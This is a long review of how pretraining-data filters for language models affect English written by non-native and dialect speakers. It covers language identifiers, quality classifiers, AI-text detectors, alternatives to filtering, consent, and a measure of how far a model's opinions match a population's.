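A site's location is a weak indicator of its owner's first language. A Korean immigrant who learned English at 30 counts as American in this study if the about page mentions Ohio more often than any other place.

Mixing the groups in this way can hide a bias. Suppose a filter removes 5% of pages by native speakers and 10% of pages by non-native writers. If non-native writers produce 15% of the American pages and 70% of the Asian ones, the filter removes 5.75% of American pages and 8.5% of Asian pages. If a fifth of the pages in each group belong to the other, the rates become 6.3% and 7.95%. The filter would then appear to remove Asian pages at only about 1.3 times the rate of American ones, even though it removes non-native writers' pages at twice the rate of native speakers'.

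The gap could also be real but have little to do with learners. A British expatriate in Hanoi whose website is full of Vietnamese addresses faces the same risk as a Vietnamese neighbour. A Korean immigrant in Ohio may face none, because sentences with typical learners' mistakes, such as a missing article or the wrong tense, still consist of English words. For a program that works from strings of letters, nothing in "Yesterday I go to school" marks it as non-English. Speech would be different, because a first language affects the sounds themselves. *Anuvani-LID* (2026) describes a system for identifying spoken Indian languages that assigned 40% of its test recordings of accented Indian English to an Indian language.

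The AboutMe study is therefore good evidence that language identifiers disadvantage English pages that contain foreign names or text in a second language, but very weak evidence about non-native English itself.

### Audits of newer corpora

Lucy and colleagues tested fastText and Gopher's rules, which current pipelines still use, but not the quality classifiers behind FineWeb-Edu and DCLM. Several 2026 audits examine current corpora by country or culture, but they cover only the text that remained after filtering, so they can't show what the filters removed.

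The largest study, *FineWeb-CLaR* (Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues, 2026), used web addresses to assign a country or territory to 25.6% of the 30.9 billion documents in FineWeb and its multilingual companion. The labels are rough, and even those in the most reliable tier matched the region stated in the page's code only 41% of the time. British English came out as the largest group, probably because American sites tend to use .com, which doesn't indicate a country.

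The audit found that Indian and American pages in English differ in subject matter far more than chance would explain, so any comparison of their removal rates would have to account for this. The audit also found at least some text from every world region on every cultural theme it examined. Earlier versions of the audit showed almost nothing from the Caribbean, but only because they used about a fiftieth of the English data.

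*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) extracted 118 million state media articles from the same two corpora, so official prose from much of the world evidently passes the filters. This doesn't show that small local publications do too.

Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, compared 1,813 pairs of American and British forms, such as different spellings of the same word. The distinction matters in India and Nigeria, where education has traditionally followed British conventions. American spellings had a share of 73% in Wikipedia, 75% in C4 and 77% in RefinedWeb. Without figures for the unfiltered web, we cannot tell whether the filters contributed to these high shares or Americans simply publish more.

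In *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing a current filter's cultural effects. They used a language model to translate about 5 million non-English web pages into English, scored the translations with the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers, and trained new classifiers to predict those scores from the original pages. They then trained language models on the top 10% of pages in each language.

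On a test of cultural knowledge, a model trained with the adapted FineWeb-Edu classifier scored 61.6%, and one trained with a classifier designed for many languages from the start scored 61.4%. A model trained with a version of the FineWeb-Edu classifier that had learned only from English pages scored slightly lower, at 59.3%. The results for single countries are too noisy to use. The French scores of 64.3% and 57.1%, for example, match 9 and 8 right answers out of 14. The experiment is mildly reassuring about pages in other languages, but it didn't examine English written outside English-speaking countries.

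### The missing test

No published study appears to have run learners' essays, or Indian, Nigerian or Singaporean English, through the quality classifiers used to build current corpora. Gururangan and colleagues scored TOEFL essays, but with a copy of GPT-3's much older filter. *Data Caricatures* tested FineWeb-Edu's classifier, along with language models prompted to rate pages, but only on American varieties of English.

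Part of the gap would be easy to fill. Al Ghussin and colleagues have released their country labels for FineWeb, so anyone could check which of the labelled pages are also in FineWeb-Edu and calculate what share of Indian, Nigerian and British pages passed its classifier. This would still compare places, so the problems of topic and authorship described above would remain.

To study learners' writing, researchers could start with the school essays by English learners and other pupils that Basu and colleagues used to test detectors. Perhaps few school essays of any kind reach FineWeb-Edu's pass mark, so researchers would need to compare scores as well as pass rates.

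*Modeling Global Syntactic Variation in English Using Dialect Classification* (2019) has already sorted Common Crawl text by country, with 71 million words of English from India, 114 million from Nigeria and 209 million from the Philippines. A page from India may contain no distinctively Indian English, so researchers would also have to check for it. *Learning to Recognize Dialect Features* (2020) offers methods for detecting 22 features of Indian English. *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?* (2026) has a smaller ready-made set of 1,490 Indian, Singaporean, Nigerian and American texts. The set needs checking before reuse, because the paper reports at least one cultural marker in every text but only 624 markers in total. Singaporean English would be a particularly demanding case, because it reduced language models' accuracy more than any other dialect tested in *Analyzing Dialectical Biases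 in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025).

The most informative experiment would again compare two versions of the same page. Editors who know Indian English would rewrite 1,000 Indian pages in standard American English, without adding facts or changing the length much. They would also polish 1,000 American pages, and the researchers would score both versions of every page with each filter. If scores rose equally for both sets, the filter would be favoring edited text in general. A larger rise for the Indian pages would be evidence of a bias against Indian English.

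A thousand pairs should be enough. If editing moved 6% of the Indian pages from fail to pass and 2% from pass to fail, the net gain would be 4 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points. The scoring would take very little computing, so most of the cost would be the editors' time.

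## Would filtering out AI-written pages also remove human ones?

Filtering with a free detector would also remove human-written pages, and pages that mix English with another language would be most at risk. The best commercial detector would remove very few human-written pages, but running it on a whole pretraining corpus could cost billions of dollars at its list price. No developer of a large language model appears to have said that it cleans its pretraining data with an AI-text detector, so the question is hypothetical for now.

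Developers have a growing motive to filter out AI-written pages. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimated that about 24% of the pages in Common Crawl's August 2026 snapshot contained AI-generated or AI-edited text, up from about 2% in December 2021. Training successive generations of models on the output of earlier ones can make them lose rare words, facts and styles and compound one another's errors, which researchers call model collapse. Developers worry that the amount of AI text on the web could accidentally cause this in their own models.

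The estimate comes from a sample of 5.1 million pages, each with at least 500 characters of text, and corrects for the errors of two detectors. AI text was most common on pages entirely in English (33%), followed by pages in English and another language (20%) and pages with no English (17%). It was more common on .com sites (30%) than on .edu and .gov sites (6% each). Pew Research Center had reported 10% for English pages, partly because it included pages with very little text. Visokay and colleagues calculate that 13% to 19% would still be flagged if they included those pages too.

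### What developers do now

Published pipelines filter pages by criteria other than whether a person wrote them. The rules that *Olmo 3* applies to Common Crawl check length, repetition, language and the share of letters and digits. *CuraWeb* (2026) describes a newer pipeline that begins by removing non-English pages, duplicates and pages from blocklisted addresses.

The Chinese company DeepSeek comes closest to saying that it filters training data with an AI detector. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes filters that remove "batched auto-generated and templated content" from web data to reduce the risk of model collapse. The description doesn't mention a detector, and a filter could find mass-produced pages by their repeated wording alone. Other companies may use detectors without saying so.

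Developers of image models have gone further. *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) describes removing AI-generated images with an in-house detector. Together with deduplication, this cut the collection from about 5 billion images to 3 billion.

*Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) found that ordinary quality classifiers used to filter text failed to separate generated text from genuine text, and scored some generated text higher than genuine text.

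Researchers have tested detectors for this purpose on a small scale. Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, repeatedly fine-tuned two small models on text that the previous generation had written. After nine rounds, with the models choosing words at random according to their probabilities, GPT-2's perplexity on human text had doubled from 29 to 59, while the newer SmolLM2's had risen only from 13.4 to 14.8. They prevented the collapse by mixing human and machine text and using a detector to decide how often to draw each passage for training. Under such a scheme, a human page that the detector mistook for machine text would be less likely to enter the training data, but no fixed threshold would exclude it.

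*No Model Required* (2026) proposes a simpler filter that measures how repetitive a text is, without using a language model. It too has been tried only on repeated fine-tuning, not on pretraining with trillions of tokens.

### False positives on pages from before ChatGPT

Visokay and colleagues measured false positives by running their detectors on 30 Common Crawl snapshots from January 2019 to December 2021, when hardly any web pages contained AI text.

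Their main detector was open Pangram, a small model that Pangram lets researchers download. The second was Binoculars, which compares a text's perplexity with a baseline. They set each detector's English threshold to flag 1% of the human texts in a benchmark of news, reviews, fiction and similar writing. On real web pages, both detectors made more errors than that:

| Human-written pages | Open Pangram | Binoculars |
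| --- | --- | --- |
| English and another language | 28.5% | 2.8% |
| English only | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| English only, .com | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| English only, .gov | 3.4% | 4.7% |
| English only, .edu | 2.2% | 4.9% |
| English only, 500 to 900 characters | 3.7% | 6.9% |
| English only, 1,800 characters or more | 5.9% | 1.3% |
| English only, most central sites | 7.9% | 3.8% |
| English only, least central sites | 2.7% | 2.9% |

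A site is central if many other well-connected sites link to it. The most central group has only about 900 sites, including WordPress.org and the Internet Archive, while the least central includes small businesses, local clubs and personal pages. Open Pangram was therefore more likely to flag a page from a famous institution than one from a small business. Binoculars did worst on short pages, as expected, because it averages over tokens.

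The 4.5% is probably too high for the web as a whole, because the researchers deliberately sampled central sites more heavily. Weighting the rate for each level of centrality by its share of all web pages gives roughly 3.2%. (This is approximate, since the shares cover pages in every language.)

The rate for bilingual pages needs more caution because the label doesn't show that the author is bilingual or that the main text mixes languages. Visokay and colleagues counted a page as bilingual if Common Crawl's language tags included English and at least one other language. The tags can reflect menus and footers, so an English blog with a Polish menu could count as bilingual, as could a Polish recipe with an English cookie notice.

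It may also help explain the errors, though nobody has tested this. The researchers extracted each page's main text before running the detectors. That would leave the recipe entirely in Polish, but open Pangram would still apply its English threshold because of the tag. Pages with no English had a separate threshold, and the study's figures imply that the detector wrongly flagged almost none of them.

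Visokay and colleagues instead point out that open Pangram's false positives cluster on particular websites, which suggests that page templates trigger them. *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026), the company's own description of an earlier commercial version, likewise warns that lists, reference sections and templated text are more prone to false positives, and recommends removing headers and footers before running the detector. If templates are the cause, a filter would delete most of the pages on some human-written sites and almost none on others.

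### Pangram's much lower figure

Pangram reports a false positive rate of 0.0041% for its commercial detector, Pangram 4 (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026, *Pangram 4 Technical Report*). That is about one human-written document wrongly flagged in every 24,000. Open Pangram's rate, 4.5%, is about 1,100 times higher.

Easier text could explain part of the gap. In *Pangram 4 review*, Kharisma (2026) reports that the company tested a million English samples from FineWeb, which leaves out much of the web's junk. The pages in the other study had passed little more than a minimum-length check.

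But Visokay and colleagues also ran Pangram 4 on 20,100 of their old pages, and it flagged only 2. Open Pangram had flagged 1,593 of the same pages, none of which Pangram 4 flagged. Two errors in 20,100 are consistent with the company's figure, though the true rate could be between about 0.001% and 0.036%. Roughly 3,800 of the pages were probably bilingual, so even if both errors were among them, the rate for bilingual pages would be about 0.05%. Pangram provided credits for the test but had no say in the research.

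Most of the gap must therefore come from the detectors and their thresholds. Pangram trained the open model on 60,000 examples from a few kinds of writing, while the commercial detector drew on a pool of 28 million documents. Emi and Spero showed with an early version of the commercial detector that training on the right kind of text can reduce errors. With no emails in its training data, it wrongly flagged 0.8% of the emails in a large collection from the energy company Enron. After they added most of the collection to the training data, it made no errors on the 1,000 emails they had held back.

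Pangram 4 might still be too expensive for a developer to use as a filter. It costs $0.05 per 100 words, according to The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake*. *Olmo 3* reports that 38.7 billion web documents were left after the first filters. If they averaged 500 words, checking them all would cost almost $10 billion. A large customer would presumably negotiate a discount or build its own detector, but any developer would still have reason to prefer a small model because of cost. Drayson and colleagues considered only detectors with fewer than 200 million parameters for this reason, and open Pangram has 3 billion.

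### What a filter would delete

Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 human-written pages in English only and 1,000 human-written bilingual pages. A filter that drops every flagged page would have these effects:

| Detector | English-only pages deleted | Bilingual pages deleted | English-only share of what is left | Bilingual share of what is left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open Pangram | 45 | 285 | 57.2% | 42.8% |
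| Binoculars | 30 | 28 | 49.9% | 50.1% |
| Pangram 4, at the company's rate | 0.04 | 0.04 | 50.0% | 50.0% |

(The last row assumes that Pangram 4's rate for English web text also applies to bilingual pages.)

Binoculars looks much fairer than open Pangram, but it would also make a poor filter. Binoculars flagged only 8% to 13% of the recent pages that open Pangram flagged. Requiring both detectors to agree would cut false positives to about 0.3% of pages with some English, but it would leave most of the AI text in the corpus.

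A real corpus also contains AI text, which is what the developer wants to remove. Take 1,000 pages of each kind from August 2026, with the estimated shares of AI text, and suppose that open Pangram catches 72% of it, as it did on one benchmark of fully AI-generated English:

| | English only | Bilingual |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pages with AI text | 328 | 202 |
| Of these, deleted | 236 | 145 |
| Human-written pages | 672 | 798 |
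| Of these, deleted | 30 | 227 |
| Human share of deleted pages | 11% | 61% |

This tradeoff might be acceptable for English-only pages, but on bilingual pages the filter would delete more human writing than AI writing. A pipeline that keeps only English would already have lost some bilingual pages at the language identification step, which also struggles with mixed languages, and the detector would then remove some of the rest.

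New language models worsen the trade-off between removing AI pages and keeping human ones. *SnapJudge* (2026) tested Pangram 4 on mathematical passages by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and Pangram labelled at most a quarter of them as AI or mixed. Mathematics is outside Pangram's main scope, so it may do better on ordinary prose. *SnapJudge* also found that retraining its own detectors on a small number of passages from the new models restored much of their accuracy.

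### Learners and AI-edited pages

None of these web tests identifies the writer's first language. The closest evidence comes from the 91 TOEFL essays. Pangram reports that its open model wrongly flagged 5.5% of them, compared with at most 2.7% of the human texts in its other tests. That is only five essays, and exam practice is a poor substitute for web pages, but the difference is consistent with critics' claim that detectors wrongly flag non-native writers more often.

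A filter might remove more of English learners' pages by correctly detecting AI use than by mistaking human writing for AI writing. Open Pangram is designed to detect AI editing as well as AI writing. In a benchmark of English texts that people wrote with help from a language model, it flagged 94%, while Binoculars flagged 34%. The models had written most of the words in a typical text, but open Pangram also flagged at least 25% of the texts in which AI had written less than a quarter of the words.

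A filter could remove a page that an engineer in São Paulo drafted in English and asked a chatbot to improve, even though the knowledge in it is the engineer's own. Non-native writers probably have more reason than most to ask for this help. The risk depends on what they ask for. In Pangram's own test with Grammarly, texts edited with the prompt "Fix any mistakes" scored close to human writing, while "Make it more detailed" raised the scores.

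A developer worried about model collapse would also need to know whether edited pages contribute to it. The experiments by Drayson and colleagues don't show this, because their machine text was written entirely by models.

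## Is the filtering worth its cost, and what are the alternatives?

Quality filtering is worth it for a developer who has a limited computing budget and wants high scores on exam-like tests. In 2024 it raised the scores of small models by several points without any extra training. Its harm to speakers of dialects and regional varieties is harder to judge, because the tests used to justify the filters barely cover their English. A 2026 study suggests that filtering's advantage shrinks, and eventually reverses, as developers train larger models for longer.

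### The gains in 2024

Developers measure what a filter adds by training identical models on equal amounts of filtered and unfiltered text. Hugging Face did this with models of 1.7 billion parameters, each trained on 350 billion tokens. According to *The FineWeb Datasets*, the model trained on FineWeb scored 33% on MMLU and 46% on ARC, a set of school science questions. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu, the filtered set, scored 37% and 57%. The models were small, so their scores are low by current standards, but they differed only in their training data.

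*DataComp-LM* compared several versions of its quality classifier, using models with 7 billion parameters. The main score averages results on 22 tasks, scaled so that 0 matches random guessing and 100 is perfect. A second score does the same for all 53 tasks.

| Reference corpus | Share of pages kept | 22 tasks | 53 tasks | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI answers and Reddit explanations (DCLM's choice) | 10% | 41.0 | 21.4 | 29.2% |
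| The same | 15% | 39.8 | 21.5 | 27.2% |
| The same | 20% | 38.7 | 20.3 | 24.2% |
| Wikipedia, Reddit-linked pages and books (like GPT-3's) | 10% | 37.5 | 20.0 | 24.4% |
| Wikipedia | 10% | 35.7 | 19.1 | 27.0% |
| Reddit-linked pages | 10% | 34.7 | 18.7 | 25.0% |

At the same scale, a model trained on RefinedWeb, which is filtered with simple rules and no quality classifier, scored 36.9 on the 22 tasks and 19.8 on the 53. The classifiers based on Wikipedia alone and on Reddit-linked pages alone did no better than this, though the comparison is rough because RefinedWeb's makers prepared their text differently. The case for filtering therefore depends much more on DCLM's newer classifier than on the older kind that critics have studied most.

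The DCLM team then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2.6 trillion tokens. It scored 64% on MMLU, two points below Meta's Llama 3 8B, which took 6.6 times as much computing to train. The training data also included code and mathematics, so the filter doesn't account for the whole result. A saving of that size matters most to universities and small companies, which can't match Meta's budget.

### What the tests leave out

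Hugging Face prompted Llama 3 to focus on grade-school and middle-school knowledge when it rated pages for FineWeb-Edu, and then tested the resulting models partly on school questions. This is reasonable if the aim is a model that knows school subjects. But the tests are in standard English, so they can't show whether the model got worse at understanding anything other than standard English.

Suppose 5 questions in a test of 1,000 depend on knowing Nigerian English, and a filter makes the model get all of them wrong. The model's score falls by half a percentage point. The margin of error on a test of that length is about three points, so the developer would not notice the drop.

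Hugging Face ran one check that included dialect, comparing how well models trained on FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu predicted text from many sources. The FineWeb-Edu model did better on Wikipedia, academic papers and code, but it had higher perplexity on tweets in African American Language, so the filter made the model worse at predicting this dialect. The filter also made it worse at predicting text from 4chan and Gab, though few people would count that as a loss because both forums are known for abuse.

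*FineVision* (2025) cites a 2024 finding about models that learn from images and their captions. Keeping only English captions raised these models' scores on Western-centred tests but harmed their cultural understanding and their performance for poorer groups. The finding doesn't transfer directly to quality classifiers, because that filter selected captions by language, but it does show that a test score can rise while a model gets worse for some of its users.

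### Training without a filter

Mohri and colleagues tested the opposite policy in 2026. They made five filtered versions of a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl. The loosest filter used only the stop-word rule, and the strictest used the full DCLM pipeline. They trained models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters on each version and on the unfiltered sample, repeating the text as often as it helped. They measured the models' average loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, on C4, FineWeb-Edu and a collection of AI-written texts.

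The unfiltered sample was the worst choice with little compute and the best with the most compute. The smallest model never did as well on the unfiltered sample as on most of the five filtered versions, however long it trained. Given enough training, models with at least 330 million parameters did better on the unfiltered sample than on any filtered version.

One likely reason is that filtered text runs out sooner. The DCLM pipeline left only about 14 million tokens of the sample, and earlier research found diminishing returns after about four passes over the same text. Mohri and colleagues also gave the DCLM version 100 million tokens to make the comparison fairer, but it still performed worse.

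They next used samples of up to 10 billion tokens and models of up to 7 billion parameters, and compared the unfiltered text only with a version filtered by rules modelled on RefinedWeb's. With a 1-billion-parameter model, the unfiltered text overtook the filtered version after about one pass over the smallest sample, three passes over 2 billion tokens and ten over 10 billion. Larger models needed fewer passes. Extending the trend to an archive of 240 trillion tokens, they estimate that leaving the text unfiltered would work best at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. That is about 2,000 times their figure for the largest pretraining runs, and ten times one forecast for 2030. The estimate is rough, since the archive is 24,000 times as large as their largest sample. As the researchers say, developers who are short of computing power should still filter.

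They also added two kinds of deliberately bad text, random strings of letters and web pages with their words shuffled. Both hurt the smallest model. But a 330-million-parameter model eventually did better with the shuffled pages than without them, except when they outnumbered the normal text by eight to one. Even then, it was still improving when training stopped. A shuffled sentence about the capital of France still has *France* and *Paris* close together, so a model can learn something from it. The one lasting harm was that the model got worse at predicting the first word of a document, where no earlier text shows whether the page is shuffled.

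These results don't measure how well a model handles dialect, because all three test collections consist of filtered or AI-written text. But they weaken the argument that dialect pages would damage a model. If a large model can benefit from pages in random order, it can presumably handle dialect words such as *finna*. The unfiltered sample also contained all the text that the English filter would have removed, yet training on it still led to better predictions of English.

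False statements are a different matter, since a model that often meets the wrong capital of France will learn it. Mohri and colleagues give a simple formula for when a filter helps. Let p be the share of relevant texts that support the right answer. If a filter keeps a share k₁ of those texts and k₂ of the texts that support a wrong answer, then

gain in the log probability of the right answer = −log( p + (1 − p) × k₂ / k₁ )

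The gain is positive only if the filter keeps a larger share of the right texts than of the wrong ones. Suppose nine local blogs give the correct date of a festival in Lagos and one polished travel site gives the wrong date. A filter that selects for polish keeps the travel site and one of the blogs. The right answer's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.5, and the formula gives a gain of −0.59. Nobody has shown that real filters do this often, but filtering by style does not guard against it.

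Other recent work supports strict filtering. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) found that German-language models learned more from several passes over a small, high-quality set than from one pass over a larger, less filtered one. The two results are compatible, because Mohri and colleagues found that unfiltered text gives better results only with a large model and often many passes, and the German study made only one pass over the larger set.

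### What quality classifiers reward

Developers often say that a classifier finds more text like the reference corpus. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, found that this isn't quite what happens. An ideal classifier would score a page like this:

score = (frequency in the reference corpus) / (frequency in the reference corpus + frequency on the web)

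Suppose one type of page has a frequency of 4 in the reference corpus and 4 on the web, so it scores 0.5. A second type has frequencies of 1 and 0.1, so it scores 0.91. The second type scores higher, although the first is four times as common in the reference corpus, because the filter raises the scores of pages that are unlike the ordinary web.

Quality filtering helps with exam-like tests, perhaps because much of the ordinary web is junk. Nait Saada and colleagues built a reference set large enough to train on directly. A model trained on that set scored 50.1% on a science test, while a model trained on web pages that a classifier picked using the set as its reference scored 53.8%. But strict filtering often made models worse at predicting the reference corpus itself.

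They also tested whether text that is high "quality" in this sense is better training data in general. If it were, a model trained on high-scoring pages should predict low-scoring pages at least as well as a model trained on the low-scoring pages. This mostly held when they made text worse by shuffling its words, but it didn't hold for the classifier's scores, which they conclude are closer to a measure of style or subject. The test didn't single out dialect, but it gives no reason to expect that training on standard prose will make up for the pages the filter removes. They advise using filters to remove bad text, not to select a tiny "golden" subset.

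Some of the problem comes from the AI model whose ratings the classifier learns to imitate. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had master's students rate 100 pages for educational value, using the same instructions as the AI. The students' scores averaged 0.77 points lower than the AI's on the six-level scale. The researchers had picked pages whose scores changed most when the pages were rewritten in Wikipedia's style, so the gap on ordinary pages may be smaller.

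### Wider reference corpora and different cutoffs

The easiest remedy is to add other kinds of writing to the reference corpus, such as Nigerian newspapers or transcribed conversation. In the DCLM comparison, the mix of Wikipedia, Reddit-linked pages and books did better on the 22 tasks than Wikipedia or Reddit-linked pages alone. But *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) found that using every available reference example lowered scores, possibly because many of the extra ones had little educational value. Even changing the random sample of examples affected which fields of knowledge the filter selected.

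The formula above shows another limit. If blogs make up 10% of the web and a developer makes them 10% of the reference corpus, a typical blog scores only 0.5, which is unlikely to put it in the top tenth. To help blogs much, the developer would have to make them far more common in the reference corpus than they are on the web. Whatever the mix, the filter will still favour the kinds of writing the developer thought to include.

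A looser cutoff needs no new data. FineWeb-Edu's cutoff of 3 leaves 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens. A cutoff of 2 leaves 5.4 trillion, according to *GneissWeb* (2025). Hugging Face chose 3 as a compromise, because stricter filtering helped on knowledge tests but not on some others, such as a test of everyday common sense. In the DCLM table, keeping 20% of pages instead of 10% lowered the score on the 22 tasks by 2.3 points, while keeping 15% made no real difference on the 53 tasks. Groups with lower scores would still lose more of their pages, but the gap would narrow.

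Separate cutoffs for each group can remove the gap altogether. Suppose a single cutoff keeps 10% of 900 American pages and 3.7% of 100 Nigerian pages. The Nigerian share of the data then falls from 10% to 3.9%. If the developer keeps the top 10% of each group instead, the Nigerian share stays at 10%, but the filtered data includes about six Nigerian pages that scored below the single cutoff.

*FineWeb2* already tunes several cutoffs for each language, including those for average word length and lines without final punctuation. Setting cutoffs by topic is feasible too. Negoiță, Masala and Rebedea (2025), in *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering*, trained one small model to label pages by topic, format and educational value, and filtering with these labels improved test scores. Setting cutoffs by region is harder, because most pages don't reveal where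 they come from. Separate cutoffs would also leave a bias within each group. For example, the Nigerian pages that pass the filter would be those most like the reference corpus.

### Language labels and multilingual filters

Identifying the language of each paragraph separately would save the English half of a bilingual page, such as the Kraków hostel's. This should take little extra computation, because the software processes the same amount of text either way. It would not help the tailor in Hanoi, whose English sentence looks Vietnamese to the software even on its own, and it could make such mistakes more common, because identifiers are less reliable on short text. A developer could reduce that risk by keeping a paragraph whose language is uncertain if the paragraphs around it are in English. Sentences that mix two languages would remain a problem.

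A multilingual quality model removes the need to choose a language before judging a page. The most thoroughly documented one is JQL, described in *Judging Quality Across Languages* (Ali, Brack and colleagues, 2025). Fifteen people rated 511 English pages for educational value, and the researchers used software to translate the pages into 35 European languages. They then used the ratings to pick the three language models that agreed best with the human raters. Those models rated up to 500,000 pages in each language, and the researchers trained small, fast models to imitate their ratings.

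They tested JQL against FineWeb2's rules by training models of 2 billion parameters in 13 languages.

| JQL's cutoff | Text kept, compared with FineWeb2's rules | Average gain on tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top 40% for all three raters | 4.8% more | 4.3% |
| Top 30% for all three raters | 15.8% less | 6.7% |

(The gains are relative increases in the probability that a model gives to the right answer, not percentage points.)

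With the looser cutoff, JQL therefore kept more text and produced better models. It also worked on Arabic, Thai and Chinese without further training, though its ratings were less accurate for Irish, Maltese and Basque. One graphics processor can rate about 11,000 pages a minute. At that speed, rating the 38.7 billion documents left after the Olmo 3 team's first filters would take about 59,000 processor-hours, which a large laboratory can afford.

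JQL does not change the definition of quality. All its ratings derive from Hugging Face's instructions about educational value, and the people who checked them saw only English pages. A lively Basque match report would presumably score as badly as an English one. The tests were versions of MMLU, ARC and a common-sense test, so they share the blind spot described above. The 35 languages did not include English, so the results don't show how JQL would treat Indian or Nigerian English.

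*Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models* (2025) supports the same conclusion for French. A multilingual classifier produced better models than either no filter or a classifier trained on translated examples. Those researchers, too, used translated tests.

### Adding text back and publishing the losses

A developer could also leave the filters alone and add text from the groups that lose the most text to them, but such text is in short supply. *Data Caricatures* tested filters on 11,787 passages of transcribed conversation in African American Language (AAL), averaging about 60 words or tokens each, or roughly 700,000 in total. A developer would have to repeat these passages about 1,800 times to make up 0.1% of FineWeb-Edu. Recording and transcribing more speech is slow and expensive, and whoever selects the speakers decides which region, age group and class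 represents the dialect.

Adding text can also lower test scores. When the DCLM team replaced a third of its filtered web text with Wikipedia, books, code and academic papers, the score on the 22 tasks fell from 31.1 to 29.9. The same additions raised the score of less carefully filtered corpora. A dialect collection would be a tiny fraction of the size of these additions, so any drop in scores would probably be very small.

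Publishing removal rates by group would let outsiders see what a filter does and compare developers, though it would not fix anything directly. Measuring a removal rate to within one percentage point takes only about 10,000 pages per group. The main weakness is that the usual dialect classifier often mislabels other pages, such as lists of rappers' names, as AAL, so a developer could improve its published figure by keeping more of those lists.

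### Consent and caricature

Some people would reply that being left out is no loss. Ziems and colleagues point out that many people whose writing is in these corpora never consented and may not know it is there. *Data Caricatures* warns that collecting more AAL without its speakers' involvement could increase risks to their privacy and spread false ideas of how they talk. Its annotators judged 28.9% of the AAL texts in C4 inappropriate for a model to generate. They thought some texts were unlikely to be by native speakers, including adverts in borrowed slang such as "Ball out by clicking the link below."

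The argument from consent is a good objection to scraping, but a poor defence of quality filters. Filters don't select pages by consent, so they can drop a blogger who would be glad to be included and keep a journalist who would not. People whose writing is missing may still have to deal with the model, for example when a hospital or a court uses it. *Data Caricatures* recommends representative AAL data for those settings.

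A stronger argument for filtering is that some dialect text is caricature, and a page of fake slang can teach a model something false about real people. C4's word list lowered the share of African American Language (AAL) texts that annotators found stereotyped or inappropriate, though they still found about a quarter of the remaining texts stereotyped. But this is a reason to choose dialect text carefully, which a classifier trained to recognise textbook-like pages was not designed to do.

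Whether to filter out a dialect also depends on what the text is for. *Data Caricatures* cites a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that answered in mainstream English. These users may still want a chatbot to understand them when they write in African American Language. A developer could include the dialect in pretraining so that the model understands it, and use post-training to stop the model from imitating it.

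*Data Caricatures* and Ziems and colleagues both argue that the people affected should help decide what goes into the data. Developers have a practical objection, since *DataComp-LM* found that human judgements of quality were of limited use for choosing training text. But *DataComp-LM* measured usefulness by test scores, and a community might want something else from the data.

Disagreement is a harder problem. Even the three annotators in *Data Caricatures* agreed no more often than chance on which texts were stereotyped. The researchers take this as a reason to involve more speakers, but it also means those speakers won't produce a single answer, so somebody would need a rule for settling disputes.

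Volunteers can't read billions of pages, but they could choose sources, write the instructions for the AI rater or label examples for it to learn from. JQL needed only 511 labelled pages to choose its raters, and a few dozen speakers of Indian English or AAL could label that many in days. Ali and colleagues did have to train their annotators first, because some had misunderstood the written guidelines.

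## Does losing this text change whose values a model reflects?

Losing a group's text makes a model worse at predicting that group's English, and probably leaves it knowing less about the group. Nobody has shown that the loss changes the values a finished chatbot expresses. Nobody appears to have published an experiment comparing the opinions of two models with the same post-training, one pretrained with a quality filter and one without. The closest experiments suggest that opinions in pretraining text can have some effect on the opinions a model expresses, but that post-training usually matters more.

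### Matching a group's views or giving it a say

People who call a model "representative" may mean that its answers match a population's opinions or that the population had a say in shaping it. A developer could match Nigerian opinions by training a model on the results of a Nigerian survey, without asking any Nigerian how a chatbot should behave. A panel of Nigerians could also decide that the chatbot should stay neutral on religion, in which case its answers wouldn't match the strong views most of them hold.

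People who write web text have some influence over a model trained on it but hardly any say, since most of them never agreed to contribute. Even the people whom developers pay to judge a model's answers may have little power because, as Ziems and colleagues point out, managers and clients often choose which values the annotators should favour. So restoring a blogger's deleted pages might bring the model's values closer to those of people like the blogger, but it wouldn't give those people a say in choosing the values.

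### A score for the match

To measure the match, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, turned 1,498 questions from Pew Research Center polls of Americans into a test called OpinionQA. They compare the probability that a model gives to each answer with the share of people who chose it. For a question with N answers in a natural order, the formula is

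score = 1 − distance / (N − 1)

The distance is the smallest total movement that would turn one set of answers into the other, counted in steps along the scale. (Mathematicians call it the Wasserstein distance.) An easy way to calculate it is to add up the gaps between the running totals:

| Answer | Model | Group | Model, running total | Group, running total | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
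| A great deal | 70% | 25% | 70% | 25% | 45 |
| A fair amount | 20% | 25% | 90% | 50% | 40 |
| Not much | 10% | 25% | 100% | 75% | 25 |
| Not at all | 0% | 25% | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The gaps add up to 110 percentage points, or 1.1 steps. Dividing by 3 gives 0.37, and subtracting that from 1 gives a score of about 0.63. The overall score is the average across all questions.

The formula accounts for how far apart the answers are. If everyone in a group chooses "a great deal", a model that always chooses "a fair amount" scores 0.67 and one that always chooses "not at all" scores 0. But a model can also score well by answering at random. If a group splits 40/30/20/10, a model that does this scores 0.83, while one that always gives the group's most popular answer scores 0.67.

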